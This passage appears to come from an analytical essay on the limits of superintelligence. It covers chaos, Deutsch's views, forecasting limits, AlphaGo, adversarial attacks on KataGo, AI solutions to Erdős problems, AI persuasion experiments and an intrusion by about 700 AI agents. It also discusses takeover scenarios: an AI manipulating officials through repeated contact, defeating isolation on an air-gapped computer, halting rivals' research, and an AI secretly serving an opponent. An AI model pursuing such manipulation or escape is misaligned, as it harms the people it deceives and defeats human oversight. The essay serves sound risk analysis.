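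However, we can know the laws without knowing everything they allow. According to the same paper, computers will never be big enough to calculate the behaviour of large objects from their smallest parts. In 1986, physicists discovered ceramics that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures most of them had thought too high, although they had known the basic equations for electrons for about sixty years. An AI could surprise us in the same way without any new physics. We can use a tested law to rule out some outcomes, but we learn little from it about how hard the others are to achieve.

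### The missing visitors

The absence of alien visitors, known as the Fermi paradox, is much weaker evidence against powers such as faster-than-light travel. How weak it is depends partly on whether aliens exist.

Suppose we start with a 1% probability that faster-than-light travel is possible. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of another civilisation within range, and an 80% chance that such a civilisation would have visited us if it could travel that fast. If faster-than-light travel is possible, there is then a 60% chance that we would see no visitors. If we assume that we would certainly see none if it is impossible, then seeing none lowers the probability that it is possible from 1% to about 0.6%.

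Even this reduction may be too large. The probes in *Eternity in six hours* could reach millions of galaxies at 80% of the speed of light, so visitors should have reached us even at slower speeds. Whatever explains their absence might also explain the absence of faster ones. The evidence also bears on what any agent can execute only when we could notice the effects from very far away. An alien superintelligence could, for example, be a brilliant persuader without anyone on Earth knowing.

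The fact that something has never happened by accident is poor evidence that an intelligent agent couldn't do it. Nielsen discusses a related argument about dangerous technology, which holds that if a catastrophic new form of water were easy to make, it would have formed by chance long ago and we wouldn't be here. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water would not search at random.

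### What chaos rules out

Chaos sets a limit that applies even to an agent that knows every physical law. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a simplified table with three round bumpers and a ball that never slows down. Two balls on slightly different paths strike a curved bumper at slightly different angles, then move apart on the way to the next one. If R is the radius of each bumper and L is the gap between them, every bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's path by at least 2L/R:

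uncertainty after N bounces ≥ (2L / R)ᴺ × starting uncertainty

With bumpers of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows fivefold at each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Measuring the starting position more precisely than an atom's width would not help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

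By the same formula, an engineer who can locate the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces. Measuring ten thousand times more precisely, down to the width of an atom, adds only about six more. A superintelligence could therefore do only slightly better than the engineer at this task.

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue more generally that people may be close to the best possible performance at a task because it is easy, as with tic-tac-toe, or because no agent can be very good at it. Weather is chaotic, for example, and forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than historical averages. Individual neurons can also behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, a superintelligence might struggle to manipulate people precisely, and copying a researcher into software would be much harder. They say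 that nobody yet knows how far chaos affects the brain as a whole.

The usual reply is that control doesn't require long-range prediction. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players catch the ball and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* remarked that control usually means avoiding difficult situations. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that fast enough vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, predictably upright. It also points out that if chaos made planning impossible for an AI, it would do so for people too.

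Feedback can keep the error in the pinball calculation from compounding. Suppose a player can nudge the ball after every bounce, and locates it each time to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The error grows to about five thousandths by the next bounce, when the player measures and corrects again. If the nudges are accurate, the error never gets much larger, however many times the ball bounces.

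Control of this kind lasts only while the controller remains in contact with its target. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested that if an AI had to keep correcting its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's mind. Another pointed out that opponents who react faster can undo a small push, even if they are much less intelligent. AI Impacts, however, considers it unlikely that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. It concludes that arguments from unpredictability suggest a smaller difference in skill but don't show that it is close to zero.

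Chaos limits any agent whose plan needs a long chain of events to go exactly right without further intervention. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which an AI sends one carefully worded email and causes a government to fall three years later, but a much weaker one when the AI can send an email every day and adjust its plan based on the replies.

### Deutsch on what people can understand

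The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that an AI could have ideas permanently beyond human understanding. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means a limit that no such help could overcome, Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

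In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch extended the argument to specialised parts of the brain. He argued that if an ability depended on special hardware, an artificial device could compute the same signals and give a person that ability. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory, and asked whether people who can't add up a bank deposit slip could invent quantum computing. Deutsch said that, barring brain damage, they could if they acquired the right knowledge and ways of thinking. He cited an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and could learn it, but will never want to enough to go through the process.

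Commenters in the thread raised further objections. One said that every real brain has finite memory, so there must be theories too large for it. Another said that a person could work through an AI's plan with a pencil without understanding it, just as a child in kindergarten can learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what they are for. A third pointed out that people can't check whether some idea is beyond them, because they would have to think of it first.

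Even if Deutsch is right, the air-conditioner example still holds. Tenth-century people had brains like ours, so on his view they could have understood refrigeration, and their descendants did about nine hundred years later. Deutsch's argument rules out strategies that people could never recognise however much time and help they had, but an AI needs only a strategy that people don't recognise before it has worked. The argument also doesn't limit what people or AIs can execute. And people who could understand a strategy in principle may still fail to find it.

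### People who have AI too

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual comparison and argue that an advanced AI should be compared with a group of people who also use AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than that group. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people owe their power mainly to technology. Humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can now alter the climate.

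They accept that chess is an exception. A person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests, because chess rewards very fast calculation. They expect few real tasks to be like that, and think people can usually give the parts that need speed to a narrow tool while keeping control of the whole task.

Comparing an AI with people who use AI tools is reasonable when the tools do what their users want, but it can hide how little the people contribute. A beginner with a chess program plays at the program's strength without being able to find its moves or explain them. The argument therefore applies to what people can carry out with help. It limits an AI's advantage over people who have equally good AI, but not what either side can do to the world. Even the limit on the advantage disappears if the people's AI is weaker than their opponent's or is secretly working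 for their opponent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that don't depend on who has which tools. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading others to act against their own interests. They think people are already near the limit at these tasks because much of the remaining error is "irreducible".

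A common measure of forecasting, the Brier score, makes this idea precise. It is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gives and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning and a forecaster says 70%. The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. Of this, 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and 0.01 from the forecaster's error. The best possible forecaster could remove only the 0.01. If most geopolitical questions are like this, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will not forecast them much better than trained people do.

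The value of p depends on what anyone could know at the time. If a better poll would have shown that the candidate's chance was 95%, the first term falls to about 0.05, and most of the error that looked irreducible came from ignorance. Forecasters therefore can't easily tell from their scores how much of their error is noise and how much comes from information they didn't have.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. He was responding to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and box-office takings. Alexander argued that sports leagues deliberately keep their matches hard to predict. On the mostly geopolitical questions of the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters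 improved on a naive guess by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for prediction markets in the sports data.

His scale runs roughly from 0 for an average person to 100 for a perfect forecaster. Professionals score 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and the best AI system so far about 30. He estimated the maximum for AI at 56, 65 or 85, using three rough analogies with earlier advances, including the progress of chess programs. If a good prediction market gives a 50% probability to an event that will happen, an AI at one of these maximums would on average give it a probability between 54% and 62%.

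Alexander calls this napkin maths and gives about 70% odds that AI will go well beyond top human forecasters. Reeves is more sceptical. He argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that Alexander extrapolates recent progress too readily, but also that Alexander would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if they proved right about irreducible error. The second point is sensible, because an AI that forecast no better than people could still be far better at designing drugs or breaking into computers.

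*AI and Its Consequences*, by contrast, gives a 60% chance that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

The idea of irreducible error fits persuasion less well. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many persuasion experiments require little of their participants. In one, the cost was giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. But swindlers and cult leaders regularly get people to act against their own interests, and no law establishes that the best of them have reached the limit of persuasion. Even if they have, an AI of equal skill could talk to millions of people at once. It could also pay people to help, which would make helping in their interest.

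Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge limits to their argument. They exclude military AI, and they say it is hard to decide how much allowance to make for human weaknesses such as impatience. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Their essay therefore covers only the stage of AI they think they can foresee.

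### Where a ceiling holds

A limit on what any agent could do is justified when someone can say exactly what restricts the available options. Nobody can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe within the rules, turn lead into gold by chemistry, or predict a pinball's next hundred bounces from its launch. These limits apply to every agent, but only while it uses these methods. For example, a player who can keep nudging the pinball doesn't need to predict where it would go without the nudges.

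Limits like these apply to few of the feats in the argument about superintelligence. Chemistry restricts what chip-melting machines could be made of, and the energy supply restricts how fast they could multiply, but no known law rules them out. No known law rules out an argument that would convince every head of government, either. Someone who calls either feat impossible without naming an obstacle shows only that they can't imagine how to do it.

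People who can see that an invention works may still fail to imagine its uses. In the nineteenth century, the chief engineer of the British Post Office is supposed to have said that the Americans needed the telephone but the British, who had plenty of messenger boys, did not.

It would be just as careless to assume that an AI could do anything nobody has ruled out. A long and serious search that finds no way to do something is some evidence that it can't be done, especially where people understand the obstacles well. But if nobody has seriously attempted a feat and no physical law forbids it, giving it a very low probability needs some other justification.

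Designers can also try to limit what an AI can do by closing a domain themselves. They might run it on an isolated computer and allow it to output only proofs that a simple program can check. This would prevent it from persuading anyone through conversation, but running the computer would still have physical effects that the designers might overlook. The people who built the accidental radio had not thought of their circuit as having an antenna. Researchers who study such isolation consider it an open question whether, even under the best conditions, the highest reasonable confidence in it would be nearer 20% or 80%.

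## What superhuman systems have done so far, compared with people

Most of the agents in this argument are hypothetical, but a few real systems already beat the best people at something. For each, we can ask whether people could have found what the system did, recognised it as good when they saw it, or carried it out themselves. Board games are the easiest place to start because their rules are fixed and professionals' games are on record.

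### Go players before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals had learned to avoid at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and its developers later said that the part of the program that imitates human play had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a person would choose that move.

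Anyone could have physically played AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, and strong players began to see its merits during the game, but finding it was hard. AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. That figure reflects how people usually play, not what they could find if they looked for unusual moves. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo rated about as unlikely, and the program replied badly and lost.

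In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, simulated 10,000 continuations for each move. The researchers scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's own choice. By this measure, professionals hardly improved over the first 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo's win and the release of similar programs in 2017.

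Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why human Go players improved, because about 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice and those improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games differ from every earlier game.

The players also got better at trying new moves. Shin and colleagues looked at the first move in each game that made it different from all earlier games. Before 2016, these moves scored 0.61 points lower on their index than other moves, so playing something new was usually a mistake. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

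There was no control group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo, but it is hard to think of anything else in 2016 that would have ended 66 years of little improvement in play. A program also did the scoring, so play that merely became more like a program's would look better. This problem is less serious than it sounds, since the program beats human players.

The machine's better moves had all been legal in 1950, but professionals who studied the game had not found them. Within a few years of seeing a machine play these moves, they learned to play many of them. The experts' long failure to find the moves was therefore weak evidence about what they could recognise and execute.

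In chess, too, some of what AlphaZero learned appears to have been new to people but within their ability to learn. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it and gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each one. All four got better at solving the positions. The sample is small, and the study can't show how many concepts the researchers failed to extract.

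### A tactic that beats the machine

KataGo also has a weakness that human players can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. It won by luring KataGo into blunders that no strong player would make, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned the tactic and used it to beat KataGo consistently without computer help. The tactic also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

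KataGo's developer tried to fix this by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack beat the December 2023 KataGo in 65% of games. After the developer added more examples, another version beat the May 2024 KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move. The positions involved are easy for a person to play correctly.

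Here a machine found a winning strategy that people had not found but could recognise and execute. The case also shows that the floor's premise about skill at every component task can easily fail. KataGo is far better than anyone at Go as a whole, but it is worse than an ordinary club player in one kind of position, and nobody would have guessed this weakness from its results against professionals.

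It would be unwise to expect a hostile AI to have a weakness that defenders can use in time. The researchers looking for a weakness in KataGo could play against it as often as they liked, but a government facing a system that somebody else controls might get only one attempt.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In mathematics, people have often searched for an answer for decades, and a computer can check a proof whoever wrote it. But announcements that an AI has solved a problem need checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions to all ten in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main website of Erdős problems, hadn't known about.

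When a company announces that its AI has solved ten problems, readers can't work out the success rate unless they know how many it tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website, picking the ones that looked hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. An AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It worked without human help or internet access, with a library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and it had $300 and 72 hours per problem.

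Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four solved none. At that rate a solution costs about $10,000, perhaps a month of an American professor's salary. Astra solved three more with bigger budgets and repeated attempts, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions.

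The most famous of the five is a question that Erdős asked in 1931, when he was 18. Take a set of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, and suppose that no two different selections from the set have the same sum. How small can N be? The powers of two always work, so four numbers can be 1, 2, 4 and 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, which brings N down from 8 to 7. Erdős conjectured that one can't go on saving like this for ever, and that there is some fixed c greater than zero for which

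N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

The best previous construction reached N = 0.22002 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can be less than any fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. The solution cost $405 and took 27 hours.

People can certainly follow the argument. It uses linear algebra, and Bloom has since recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he finds more natural. Another of the five, a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs, was solved with an elementary argument. Astra solved it in all six attempts, one of which cost $47. Mathematicians had not found these arguments, although most problems on the list had received a lot of attention. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can sometimes be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone happened to miss, and that experts will need time to decide how much of the new proofs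 is original.

Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions from repeated attempts at the colouring problem contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions of another problem, about prime factors of sums, also contain three. If known methods can produce at least three solutions to a problem, people had at least three chances to find one, so it seems more likely that they had not finished searching than that the answer was beyond human ability.

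By 29 October 2026, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, according to its web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Seven hundred manuscripts and an enzyme

OpenAI published ten results in August. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 and includes a Lean proof for each. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error that ruined a central argument and the other two depended on that manuscript.

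OpenAI also corrected 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the rest to be right or fixable, but he also expects some to contain errors that may be serious.

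Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it includes only the errors that people noticed in a few weeks. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him and one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

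OpenAI said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If a good mathematician settles two problems of this kind a year, settling 372 would take 186 years. This comparison makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI has not published the problems it failed to solve, which it says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could probably judge any one of these results, but judging all of them would take too long to matter to OpenAI. A referee who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need about 30 years to read them all.

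Some of the manuscripts are hard to follow even individually. One mathematician wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems, and another dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. So far, bad writing seems to explain these complaints, rather than ideas that are beyond the readers.

When an AI system finds a result that people were already close to, people may dispute whether humans could have found it themselves. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and said its model had needed 88 hours. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that the company had seen their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

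A milder version of the same argument arose in biology that month. The AI company Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to discover an enzyme system, and a group in Copenhagen said that it had been studying the system for four years. If the group already understood most of the system, its work is the human counterpart, but if it had only puzzling measurements and no explanation, Claude added the part that people had not found. Dated notebooks would be better evidence than press releases for settling this. An open problem in mathematics is a clearer test because everyone agrees beforehand on what is unknown.

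### Out-arguing the debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them included four world champions. The rating changes below are relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

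| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | Another 8 hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

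No individual outperformed the AI. The best person in the first two studies achieved an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

The AI persuaded people more than coached debaters did because it wrote more, and faster. A debater's reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words and a coached debater fewer than 300. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of such claims predicted very well how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

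So the debaters could think of the arguments, see that they were good and make them, but they couldn't type fast enough. A fairer human counterpart might be a debater with a file of prepared paragraphs, or several debaters answering one person together. The experiment allowed neither. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and prevented people from typing while they waited for a reply. The comparison was therefore with trained people who lacked the simplest tools, a weaker opponent than Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

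Agreeing with a policy is also different from acting against one's own interests. A further study came closer to testing the latter by giving people a £1 bonus and asking them to donate it to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. Donating is a real action at the donor's own expense, though the expense was only a few pence. The result is evidence against the view that professionals were already near the limit of persuasion, but it leaves the exact prediction about self-harming choices untested.

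Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. To keep a minister's support for years, an AI would have to keep talking to the minister, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

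Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about geopolitical forecasting. An AI system has since won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. This result also doesn't quite test the prediction, because the tournament mixes geopolitics with other subjects and its human entrants are mostly individuals competing in their spare time. A single win may also be due largely to luck. If ten AI systems and one person were all equally good, an AI system would win ten tournaments out of eleven on average. A proper test would compare the best systems with a well-organised human team several times, using only geopolitical questions.

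### Seven hundred agents

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published an account of a computer intrusion in which about 700 AI agents took part. Network intrusions by people are common, but ones with that many participants are less common. Someone who wanted 700 skilled people would have to find them, pay them and rely on all of them to keep the plan secret.

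We can infer less from the number of agents about how much they achieved. Near-identical agents may try the same thing at the same time, and seven good specialists might have done as well as all 700. Finding out would require seeing how the outcome changed with fewer agents, and real incidents don't provide that comparison. The case does show that assembling a large group for a harmful purpose, historically one of the hardest parts, can be easy for software.

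### Hours of human work as a unit

Comparisons between AI and people often end up in hours. METR's measure, the time horizon, is the best known. It starts from tasks for which there is a figure for how long a skilled person takes. An AI attempts them all, and its success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

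Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. With b equal to 1, an AI with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour ones. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works, which may be minutes. Nor does a 16-hour horizon mean that the AI can replace a person for 16 hours, since it fails at half the tasks of that length.

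METR calls its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because few of its tasks are that long. If there were five such tasks and an AI solved four, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be anything from 28% to over 99%, and its horizon would be just as uncertain. If it solved all five, the results would fit any horizon of about that length or longer. Adding longer tasks would help, but that requires paying experts to spend weeks on each one.

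Some of the human times are only informed guesses. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, estimates that a person would take about 20 hours to complete its simulated 32-step cyberattack. The simulation is still useful for comparing one AI with another, because both face the same steps.

Recorded times can understate the work a task takes when they include only people who finished. Suppose ten experts try a hard task. One succeeds after ten hours, and the other nine give up after twenty hours each. The recorded time is ten hours, but the group worked 190 hours for one success. The larger figure is the relevant one for an employer who wants the job done, and for estimating how much human labour an AI replaces.

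When nobody has completed a task, there is no human completion time to compare with a system's. Erdős's question about sums was open for 95 years, and Astra answered it in 27 hours. Dividing one by the other gives a speed-up of about 31,000, but that number is almost meaningless because nobody was working on the problem for most of those years, and no one recorded the hours that mathematicians did spend. We know only that the human time is longer than whatever they had put in by 2026. Medical researchers have the same kind of data when a trial ends with some patients still alive, since they know only a minimum survival time for each of those patients.

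Another measure is how long a mathematician takes to understand the finished solution. This measures recognition well, but it would make the problem look easy, because the 95 years were spent finding the argument. Specialists could also estimate how long the problem would otherwise have stayed open, but they were wrong about whether the conjecture was true.

Human hours therefore work best as a measure for jobs people do routinely, where an AI competes with a known wage. They become less informative where superhuman ability would begin. Success rates on a fixed list at a fixed price remain more informative there, because a result of two out of 68 for $300 each means the same thing whether or not any person could have achieved it.

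### Speed, scale or a new kind of strategy

In persuasion, the AI's advantage was speed, and it disappeared when the AI had to slow down. In the intrusion, the advantage was scale. In the rewriting of the Bun toolkit in under two weeks, it could have been either speed or scale. The advantage in mathematics is harder to classify. Astra made a search that people could have made but hadn't, at a price that allows thousands of attempts, so speed and scale explain much of the advantage. Whether they explain the answer to Erdős's oldest question depends on how new the idea behind it is, which its readers are still working out.

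Go is the best candidate for a difference in kind between superhuman systems and people. The professionals of 1990 had already had decades to improve, so more hours would probably not have led them to modern play. But the difference was in the ability to find better strategies, and it shrank once people had those strategies to copy. None of these cases shows a strategy that people still could not recognise after seeing it work and studying it for a while, so there is as yet no clear modern equivalent of the air conditioner in the tenth century.

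These cases are less reassuring than they seem, because in each one people had a way to check that the strategy worked: the score at the end of the game, the Lean checker, or the volunteer's second rating. People would probably not have studied move 37 if AlphaGo had lost. An AI's plan for a treaty or a coup comes with no such check, and these cases don't show whether people can judge a plan without one.

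Games and benchmarks also give machines easier conditions than most of the feats in the larger argument would. A Go program can practise on millions of games, and Astra could fail at a problem five times without harm. The benchmark also supplied the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that choosing the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. An AI trying to halt its rivals' research would have to decide for itself what to attempt, from incomplete information, and might not get a second try.

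The results should carry over best to work where a fast, inexpensive AI can try many things and keep what passes a test, such as writing software, designing a molecule that a simulation can test, or finding the weak point in a contract. They carry over much less well to negotiating or building a factory, where each attempt is slow and other people react to it. Even in Go, a closed game, KataGo's long record of victories came against opponents who all played more or less the way its training had prepared it for, and people have beaten it by playing differently.
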